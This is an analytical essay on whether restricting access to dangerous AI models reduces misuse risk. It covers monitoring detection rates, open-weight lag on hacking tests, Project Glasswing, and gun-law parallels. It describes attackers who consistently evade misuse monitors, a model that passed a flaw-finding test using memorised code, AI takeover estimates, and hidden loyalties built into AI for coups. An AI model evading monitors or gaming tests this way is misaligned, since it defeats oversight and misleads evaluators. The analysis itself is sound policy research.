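Once an attacker has an account, the developer can still catch him while he uses it. Redwood Research assumes that a bioterrorist needs at least 100 answers from a model and that monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query. If the queries are independent, the probability that all 100 go undetected is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, which gives the example's detection rate of 99.4%.

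If 200 people tried, there would be a 70% chance that at least one finished undetected. The chance passes 50% at 117 attempts (own calculation).

Righetti's rates imply far fewer attempts, about five a year from his three groups if everyone had access to advanced AI. Even if all these attackers used the monitored service, one would escape detection about every 32 years, and many of those would fail to start an epidemic (own calculation).

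The result depends on how many answers an attacker needs. An attacker who needs only 30 escapes 21% of the time, and one who needs 10 escapes 60% of the time (own calculation). Redwood Research acknowledges that the danger could come from a few very good answers, but considers this less likely than an attacker needing many hours of advice.

The assumption that each query is caught or missed independently of the others is more doubtful, because a method that hides one query will probably hide the next. The table keeps the average chance of catching a query at 5% but assumes that some attackers can evade the monitoring every time. The chance of catching a query from any other attacker is then slightly above 5% (own calculation).

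| Attackers who always evade monitoring | Attackers caught within 100 queries | Expected number missed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 98.4% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 89.7% | 21 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 100 |

If one attacker in ten can always evade the monitoring, 17 times as many attackers get through as under independence. A developer could not see this from the average rate per query, because that rate is the same in every row.

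Redwood Research recognises that its scheme would fail against someone who could consistently evade the monitors. It proposes using several different monitors and banning users who probe them, so that an attacker has few chances to learn what works. It would also have teams of experts try to get about 50 dangerous queries through. This is more informative than measuring the catch rate on single queries, because it would reveal a method that works repeatedly.

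Dependence between queries can also help the developer, because a question that looks innocent alone may look suspicious after 40 others. Redwood Research would let the monitors see some of a user's earlier queries, and the third tier of Feldman and colleagues' scheme relies on the same idea. This requires the host to keep some record of what users have done, which companies may resist. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise to retain none of their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Without retained data, a human reviewer cannot look back over months of queries.

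Monitoring gets easier as the number of users falls. Suppose a developer's reviewers can read 10,000 queries a day and each user sends ten. With 100 million users, the reviewers see one query in 100,000. With 100,000 users, they see one in 100, which is ten times the share that Redwood Research assumes in its example (own calculation with invented numbers). Reducing the number of users can therefore lower q even if it excludes attackers at the same rate as everyone else.

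If monitoring leads to an arrest, it can also lower the baseline risk, B. Someone who would have attacked even without the model, but was caught after applying for access, no longer poses a risk with or without the model.

### Adding the routes together

The table follows 100 equally dangerous would-be attackers through each route. The 6 successful applicants come from the earlier example, and the assumption that monitoring misses 10% of attackers roughly matches the third row of the table above. The other inputs are also invented, except for the share of attackers who already work for a customer, which equals the headcount ratio after a thousandfold cut (own calculation).

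| Route | Attackers who get access | Average number who get enough help |
|---|---|---|
| Apply and pass the vetting | 6 | 0.6 |
| Already work for a customer | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Use someone else's account | 2 | 0.2 |
| Obtain stolen weights | All 100, in one year out of 20 | 5 |

After allowing for the years in which a leak makes the other routes unnecessary, q is 5.8%. Halving the number of attackers who pass vetting lowers q only to 5.5%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to 3.3%. Without theft, q would be 0.8% and the added risk would fall about 120-fold.

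On these numbers, vetting keeps out attackers better than a random cut of the same size would if the developer reduces the number of users by a factor of less than 17. With a larger reduction, vetting keeps out a smaller share of attackers than of other users.

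## What can excluded attackers use instead, and how soon?

An attacker who fails the vetting for one model may only have to wait for another that does the same job. The diffusion lag, T, is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted system and its wide availability elsewhere. After that, keeping attackers out of the first system does little good. In the formula B + q × U, the baseline, B, has risen because it includes the help attackers get from other AI systems, and the added risk, U, has fallen to almost nothing. Even a restriction with a q of 1% then barely lowers the total risk.

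### Where an equivalent comes from

Even if nobody steals the weights, a rival developer or the one that imposed the restriction can release an equally capable model for general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI put models on general sale with cyber capabilities comparable to those it had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. That would make T two weeks, though attackers may have gained less than this comparison implies, because a model on general sale usually refuses some requests that a restricted version accepts.

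Refusals matter much less for an open-weight model because anyone can download and modify its weights. In 2026, most of the leading open-weight models came from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, which makes GLM, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, but it requires access to the stronger model, so restricting that model can lengthen T as well as lower q. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models so far in exploiting software flaws. That would make sense if Kimi had learned from public versions that refuse such tasks, but this is conjecture.

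Finally, building an equivalent system costs less every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) attributes this to cheaper computation and to better algorithms, which achieve more with the same amount of computation. Training a program to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

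The computing power a dollar buys is estimated to double about every two years, and the computation needed for a given result in image classification to halve every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of that result every six and a half months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $170,000 five years later (own calculation, assuming that other kinds of AI improve as fast as image classifiers did).

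### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model each year. In their example, the companies that spend the most are the first to reach a dangerous capability. Smaller companies reach it later, and individuals and academic groups later still, by which time the biggest spenders have better models.

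Because of the access effect, a restriction on any one capability becomes less effective over time. The performance effect means that developers have to keep restricting new capabilities as they appear, but it also means that defenders who use the leading developers' models can stay ahead of attackers who use older ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use this advantage to detect and block attacks.

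That advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Software has a limited number of flaws, for example, so no later model can beat one that finds them all. Being ahead may also help little where attack is easier than defence. According to the paper, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

The example assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. Open-weight releases break this assumption because an individual can get a capability on the day any developer publishes it. T then depends on how far the best open-weight developer is behind the leader, and hardly at all on what an attacker could afford to train. T may also be short for specialised tools. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, so many more groups could afford to train something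 like it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between the release of a new open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index and found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Its figure from October 2025 was three months.

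*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December, it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The measured lag therefore depends on whether one measures on the day of a release or between releases. Other major open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

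*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

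The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it matches a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August, and CAISI put it about four months behind on hacking, as reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In the spring, Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

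| Measured by | Date | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Lyptus Research | April 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, in Kumari | September 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
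| Raschka | November 2026 | General | 2 months at release |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind on hacking than on other skills, and CAISI's suggest the opposite. All the figures put the lag on hacking at between four and seven months. We calculated CAISI's July figures ourselves from release dates.

### Benchmarks and dangerous capabilities

T may be longer than these measured lags. T starts when a capability first appears in a restricted system, but Raschka starts counting when a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

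Claude Mythos Preview allows a more direct measurement of T, because Anthropic restricted access to it from the start, on 7 April 2026. In July, AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability. A month later, GLM-5.3 came close on at least one test. Kumari reports that when Anthropic had both models try to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. On that test, T was between four and five months.

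By then, Anthropic had a stronger restricted model, Mythos 5, which is consistent with the performance effect. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). An attacker who only needs to find flaws may therefore get an equivalent model months before one who needs a model to exploit them.

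High scores on public tests can also make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90% on a public test of software repair. On a test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 80%. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, but not on private ones. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a related problem, which the security company Irregular found when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in public code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized in training. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the effect on the measured lag is unclear.

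On the other hand, an attacker may not need a model as reliable as the best one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports ten runs of the 32-step network attack with Kimi K3. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once. If each run has a one in ten chance of success, seven runs give a better than even chance of at least one success (own calculation). Repeating the attack would be harder against a real company, whose security staff might notice the failed attempts. Repetition also didn't help on the hardest test of exploiting software flaws, where Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level in 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 of them on average.

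Price matters too, especially for ordinary crime. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on an article in WIRED, describes a test by the evaluation company Vals in two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the goals at $17 to $46 per attempt, while an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% at $2 to $3. A criminal with many possible victims might prefer the DeepSeek model even if he had access to both.

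An attacker who wants to run a model on his own machine may have to wait longer, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. Renting a server avoids most of this wait but may leave a record.

None of these measurements gives a lag for biology. AISI warns against extending its results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. To estimate T for Righetti's laboratory threshold, someone would have to repeat a trial like Hong and colleagues' with both restricted and open-weight models.

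### Adding time to the calculation

Suppose that a system would add the same risk, U, every year over a horizon of H years if everyone could use it. The total added risk is then about U × H, as long as it is small. A restriction cuts the yearly added risk to q × U, but only for the first T years. It therefore averts U × (1 − q) × T, and the share of the added risk it averts is

T(1 − q)/H

If T is six months, H is five years and q is 1%, this share is 0.5 × 0.99/5, or about 10%, because the restriction averts 99% of the added risk but only for a tenth of the period.

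In this formula, time usually matters more than vetting. With q at 5.8%, as in the last section's example, the restriction averts 9.4% of the added risk. Perfect vetting would raise that share to 10%, and so would lengthening the lag by 11 days (own calculation).

The share also depends on the time horizon H, which the analyst chooses. The same six-month delay averts about half of the added risk over one year but only 5% over ten years, although the absolute reduction is the same. In Righetti's scenario, where the added risk is 0.973 percentage points a year, the delay averts about 0.48 percentage points in total. About 200 such delays would prevent one epidemic on average (own calculation).

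The delay can avert more risk if defenders use it. If they build defences during those six months that halve the remaining added risk, the restriction and the defences together avert about 55% of the five-year added risk. This figure assumes that nobody would ever have built the defences without the delay, but defenders might have built them anyway, only later. The table assumes that the restriction leads to defences after six months and varies how long they would have taken under open access (own calculation, as a share of the five-year added risk with open access and no new defences).

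| When the same defences would have arrived under open access | Share averted by the restriction |
|---|---|
| Never | 55% |
| After two years | 25% |
| After six months | 10% |

In the last row, the defences still halve the risk from the seventh month, but the restriction deserves no credit for that.

The formula treats a dangerous capability as a single event, but developers can restrict every new generation of models. If all of them did so, excluded attackers would always be one lag behind the newest models. Suppose the added risk doubles each year as models improve. A constant six-month lag would then keep that risk 29% lower at any given time than under open access (own calculation, ignoring q). This 29% reduction would last as long as developers kept restricting new models, but the risk would still double every year.

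### Is a few months' delay worth having?

People who disagree about restricting access often disagree about how long T is, or could be, and what defenders can do before it runs out.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that trying to keep a capability scarce indefinitely will fail as costs fall, so societies should use the interval to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) and divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. A hospital, for instance, could patch its software and keep backups so it can reopen quickly after an attack.

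There is some evidence that defenders use the interval. Kumari reports that Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on 13 American firms with access to the model. The number of flaws these firms disclosed rose by about 120% relative to 267 Chinese technology firms without access, or roughly 36 more per firm a month on a base of 29. Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, the rise was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have differed from the comparison firms in ways besides access.

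Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair, and publishing the repair can help attackers before then. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Some organisations also adapt slowly. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Halving the risk from epidemics in six months would be harder still, because new vaccines and better ventilation take longer to reach people than a software update.

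*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists permanently. It compares advanced AI chips to the material for nuclear weapons and recommends that governments track the chips and that developers protect their weights and add safeguards. If this worked, T would be as long as H, and the restriction would avert everything except q. But for delay alone to avert half of the added risk over five years, T would have to reach two and a half years, four to eight times the lags measured for hacking in 2026 (own calculation). No single developer can achieve a delay that long, because every capable developer would have to withhold its weights. The proposal is more persuasive for biology, where adaptation is slow, than for software.

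Others think that T is already close to zero. In June 2026, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that models equivalent to Anthropic's Fable 5 were already public. That month, Tom Uren made a similar argument about Mythos in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). If they were right, U was close to zero and the restrictions only inconvenienced legitimate users.

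The test results don't support this objection for the most capable hacking models. In CAISI's test of building attacks from known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 21%. CAISI had turned off some of GPT-5.5's safeguards, which the public could not do. The objection is stronger for less demanding tasks, where several models may be good enough, and it gets stronger over time. Within about two months, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on the Chrome test.

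Even where T has run out, the consequences may be less serious than the restriction's supporters feared. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had changed and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. Later in October, so many serious software flaws came to light that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word.

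Neither the calm nor the October disclosures settles the question. If little happened at first because defenders had spent four months repairing flaws, the calm is evidence that the restriction helped. Many of the October disclosures may have come from defenders looking for flaws to repair. A better test would compare attacks on software that defenders had checked using restricted models with attacks on similar software they had not checked this way.

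### Do excluded attackers give up?

The time formula assumes that, until an equivalent system arrives, excluded attackers do nothing more than they would have done without the system. They might instead find another way to do as much harm. Australia's gun laws took a weapon away from almost everyone, and researchers have measured what happened next.

In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments then agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles and some shotguns for most civilians, to require a genuine reason for owning any gun, and to buy back the banned weapons. They collected about 650,000. In *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia, 1979–2013*, Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016) found 13 shootings that killed at least five people, excluding the gunman, in the 18 years up to 1996, and none from then until May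 2016.

Two shootings met that definition in the 29 years from 1997 to 2025. If the earlier rate had continued, there would have been about 21. In May 2018, a man killed six members of his family at Osmington in Western Australia, and in December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The yearly rate fell about tenfold, but with so few cases the true fall could be anywhere from 2.4-fold to 95-fold (own calculation, exact 95% interval).

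A fall this large is unlikely to be chance, but the law may not have caused all of it. Chapman and colleagues found that total gun deaths fell faster after 1996, but that suicides and homicides without guns fell even more, so they could not attribute the change in gun deaths to the law. *Mass Shootings in Australia and New Zealand* (McPhedran and Baker, 2011) points out that New Zealand had kept many of the weapons Australia banned and had also had no mass shootings since 1997. New Zealand has only about a fifth of Australia's population, though, so a period without mass shootings there is weaker evidence. In 2019 an Australian man killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch with guns that included semi-automatic weapons he had bought in New Zealand. Counts of shootings in Australia exclude this attack, although he may be an example of an attacker who went around the ban by getting guns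 in another country.

Some killers in Australia used other means. An arsonist killed 15 people in a Queensland hostel in 2000, a driver killed six in Melbourne in 2017, and a man with a knife killed six in a Sydney shopping centre in 2024. Nobody can know whether any of them would have used a semi-automatic rifle if one had been easy to buy. But if most would-be mass shooters had switched methods, there would have been about 19 more attacks by other means than would have happened anyway.

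The Bondi attack also shows the limits of vetting. One of the gunmen had a firearms licence and legally owned six guns, so the law had not excluded him. In January 2026, the Australian parliament approved a second national buyback.

The Australian case suggests that many excluded attackers give up, or at least do less harm, if the restriction lasts. But someone has to make, smuggle or steal a gun, and Australia could keep most of the banned ones out for decades. Anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost, and attackers shut out of Mythos Preview in April only had to wait until August for something close to it.

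## Can restricting access make the danger worse?

The calculations so far assume that a restriction does not change the success probability, s, of the attackers it fails to stop. That assumption fails if the restriction also shuts out defenders. Suppose 100 attackers a year each have a 1% chance of success, so that one attack succeeds in an average year. Shutting out 90 of them lowers the average to 0.1. If defenders lose the same tool and each remaining attack becomes twice as likely to succeed, the average is 0.2, and the risk has fallen fivefold instead of tenfold. If each becomes ten times as likely to succeed, the average returns to one and the restriction has no benefit (own calculation with invented numbers).

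These increases in s are relative to open access. A hospital that never gets a restricted model is easier to break into than it would be if its own staff could use the model, but no easier than it was before the model existed.

### Attackers who never needed the model

The example assumes that excluded attackers do nothing, but most criminal hackers would carry on without the model. In an earlier example, 10,000 hackers carried out 150,000 successful attacks a year with a model, and 100,050 if only ten of them kept access. Suppose defenders who have the model can stop 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With open access, 90,000 attacks succeed. If the restriction shuts out every defender, 100,050 succeed, which is 11% more than with open access.

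Trusted access avoids this by letting some defenders in. The table shows how many they must protect (own calculation with invented numbers).

| Share of attacks aimed at targets that vetted defenders protect | Successful attacks a year | Compared with open access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,050 | 11% more |
| 25% | 90,045 | About the same |
| 50% | 80,040 | 11% fewer |
| 100% | 60,030 | 33% fewer |

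A few hundred organisations could protect far more than a quarter of all targets if they write the software that everyone else runs. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist's office that installs the update benefits without having access to the model. The vetted organisations protect fewer targets if hackers mostly exploit badly configured networks or software that a firm wrote for itself. Hackers may also move from protected targets to unprotected ones, which would make the figures in the lower rows too optimistic.

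### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to put Mythos Preview to defensive use before similar models spread. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a gap that large suggests defenders without Mythos were missing many flaws.

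Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, fixed flaws much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself and by May had reported 530 serious flaws. Maintainers had fixed 75 of these, and some asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of 629 repairs, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

Critics outside the programme think these results are poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells information about software flaws, counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger. This count may be low because the ledger gives details only of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. VulnCheck compares the 217 repairs with 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because those findings are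 what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, which are all crashes and suspected flaws, counted before anyone has checked them.

VulnCheck's stronger complaint is that Anthropic now leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, accepted six as minor flaws, and had nine left to assess. Of the 25 assessed reports, 24% were real (own calculation), while Anthropic claims a rate of 94% across its reviewed findings. Curl may not be typical, but every false report takes up time that maintainers could have spent fixing real flaws.

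Until someone repairs a flaw, anyone else who finds it can use it. VulnCheck counts more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger, up from two in September, and argues that other people are finding the flaws before they are repaired. Some duplicates may be two of Claude's own reports on the same flaw. But Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has also seen researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already identified. Attackers could find such flaws too.

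This delay weakens the case for giving everyone the model. If volunteers cannot repair the flaws they already know about, more people searching would produce more reports but few extra repairs, and s would hardly change. Companies that repair their own code would probably gain most from wider access to a stronger model. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these firms not having to wait for volunteers.

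How much defenders would gain from access depends on how much better the restricted model is than other models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction withheld little from either defenders or attackers. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The tests in the previous section showed a wider gap between models in exploiting flaws than in finding them, so a restriction takes more from attackers than from defenders, who mainly need to find and repair flaws.

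Of the 442 flaws that Anthropic found and that have a public identifier, VulnCheck knows of two (0.45%) that attackers have exploited. It concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the rate is not unusually low. Hackaday reports that about 95,000 flaws received an identifier in 2026 and that only around 200 of that year's flaws (0.2%) are on the US government's list of exploited ones. VulnCheck's list differs from the government's, and two cases are too few to compare rates. Timely repairs would also keep the rate low.

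Security fixes may have to reach users faster in future. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one group of attackers can now turn a newly published fix into a working attack without a human. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. A small firm that takes weeks to install them would be exposed to such attacks even if it had access to the best model.

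### Defence against epidemics

Far fewer people need a biology model for defence. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories might use one to protect people who don't need to use it themselves.

In Righetti's model, losing these defenders would mainly raise the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, or the number of deaths if it does. The yearly risk is 1.14% with open access to advanced AI and 0.17% after a random hundredfold cut in access. To cancel that reduction, the restriction would have to make a release 6.6 times as likely to become an epidemic, which is impossible because the chance is already 20% and can rise at most fivefold. Deaths per epidemic could still rise enough to cancel the reduction (own calculation).

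The margin is much smaller if AI helps attackers less. If it makes everyone only 1.42 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, as Hong and colleagues' trial tentatively suggests, the same cut lowers the risk from 0.23% to 0.16%. The benefit would then disappear if the chance of escalation rose from 20% to 28% (own calculation).

Developers can reduce this danger by giving a few defenders access. Admitting 1,500 randomly chosen biology PhDs instead of nobody raises the total risk by less than 1%, so it is worthwhile if their work makes epidemics just 1% rarer or less deadly. Admitting all 150,000 PhDs is worthwhile only if their work cuts the expected harm by at least 43% (own calculation).

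### The misuse-use trade-off

Defence is only one of the legitimate uses that people lose. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

- The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use.
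- The targetedness ratio shows how much more the restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. It combines how often the restriction catches each kind of use with how much it reduces the uses it catches.

The paper's text inverts the second ratio at one point, but its equation uses the form given here. If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

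Suppose that each year a model's legitimate uses are worth $10 billion and its misuse does $1 billion of damage. A developer who blocks 99% of legitimate use and 94% of misuse prevents $0.94 billion of damage but loses $9.9 billion of legitimate value, which is about $0.10 of damage prevented per dollar lost. If the developer instead blocks only dangerous requests from unvetted users, and this prevents the same misuse while losing 2% of legitimate use, the loss is $0.2 billion, or $4.70 of damage prevented per dollar lost (own calculation with invented numbers).

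The calculation needs an accurate figure for how much misuse a restriction prevents. In the hacking example without vetted defenders, successful attacks rise by 11%, so that figure is negative. The restriction then fails no matter how little anyone values the legitimate uses.

Anderljung and Hazell think that limits on capabilities are most justified when the harm is large, later defences are weak, and the limit can be precise. Their example is a drug-discovery program that two researchers used in 2021 to list over 40,000 toxic molecules within hours on an old laptop. Chemical weapons are hard to defend against, and an approval process could still let scientists who work on countermeasures see such results. Spear phishing, which tricks people with messages tailored to them, is harder to limit precisely. A fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to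 stop the fraud would also block many marketing emails. For phishing, they suggest recording suspicious requests and investigating users who make them repeatedly.

Some losses don't appear in any company's accounts. If academics can't study a model, for example, they can't warn anyone about its faults.

### Greenblatt's estimate for open weights

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has made the most explicit attempt to compare deaths from misuse with the benefits of openness. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, he considers open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

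Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives only 30,000 deaths. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. He does say that a few extremely deadly events would account for much of the total. Righetti's central values imply about 24,000 added deaths a year (own calculation), from a larger increase in probability (0.97 percentage points) and a lower average toll (2.5 million).

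Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that open weights bring economic benefits that large. But he thinks their benefits probably outweigh their harms, because he expects them to reduce the greater danger of powerful AI systems taking control from humans. Researchers outside the AI companies can study and modify an open model freely, and the public learns what AI can do.

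Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000 (own calculation), an effect too small to measure. If open weights instead raised the toll by the same fraction, they would add another 100,000 expected deaths. He accepts that they might do some harm of this kind by helping outsiders build more capable systems.

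Several readers challenged Greenblatt's assumptions. One wrote that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models and preferred much smaller ones, which could provide most of the research benefit with less danger. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use some fairly large models, but he agreed that further open releases might hardly matter. Another reader pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive plan they could. Greenblatt answered that we can't confidently rule out a slightly competent attempt, and that a small chance of one is enough for his estimate. A third reader thought 0.1% was too low. Others worried that a state such as North Korea could adapt a model it couldn't build itself. Some suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to protect their business.

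Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He would probably oppose open weights for models that could speed up AI research by about half, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. He also thinks stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk from the weaker models. Those checks would work whether or not the weights were public.

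### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open weights argued instead in 2024 that critics should measure marginal risk, which is how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as search engines. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and found that existing research was not good enough to show how large the marginal risk was. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil liberties group, made the same comparison that March. It called for more rigorous research and warned the US government against broad regulation based on speculative risks.

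The principle still holds, and the added risk, U, follows it. But researchers have since collected much of the missing evidence, though more for hacking than for biology.

Open-weight models have also become part of the baseline. When a strong one is already available, releasing another adds little risk, so each developer can truthfully say that its release hardly matters. If ten successive releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, together they add one percentage point (own calculation), but a rule based only on the risk added by each release would allow all ten.

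### A small group with sole access

Cutting the number of users can increase another danger. If only a few people control a very capable system, they may be able to cause harm with it that nobody could cause if everyone had it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that can do their work would remove that need. The paper warns that leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, that someone could build secret loyalties into a system, and that a small group could gain exclusive access to abilities such as planning and hacking.

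Let C be the yearly risk that the people who control a system misuse it in this way. The total after a restriction is then

B + q × U + C

Reducing the number of users lowers q but not C. It may even raise C, because outsiders have less to resist with and are less likely to notice what is happening. In Righetti's scenario, a random hundredfold cut in users removes 0.96 percentage points of yearly risk. If the cut also raised C from 0.1% to 0.3%, the net reduction would be 0.76 points. A thousandfold cut removes only another 0.009 points, so the extra restriction would do more harm than good if it raised C by even one in 10,000 a year (own calculation with invented values of C). Adding the two risks together treats a coup and an epidemic as equally bad, which is a judgement.

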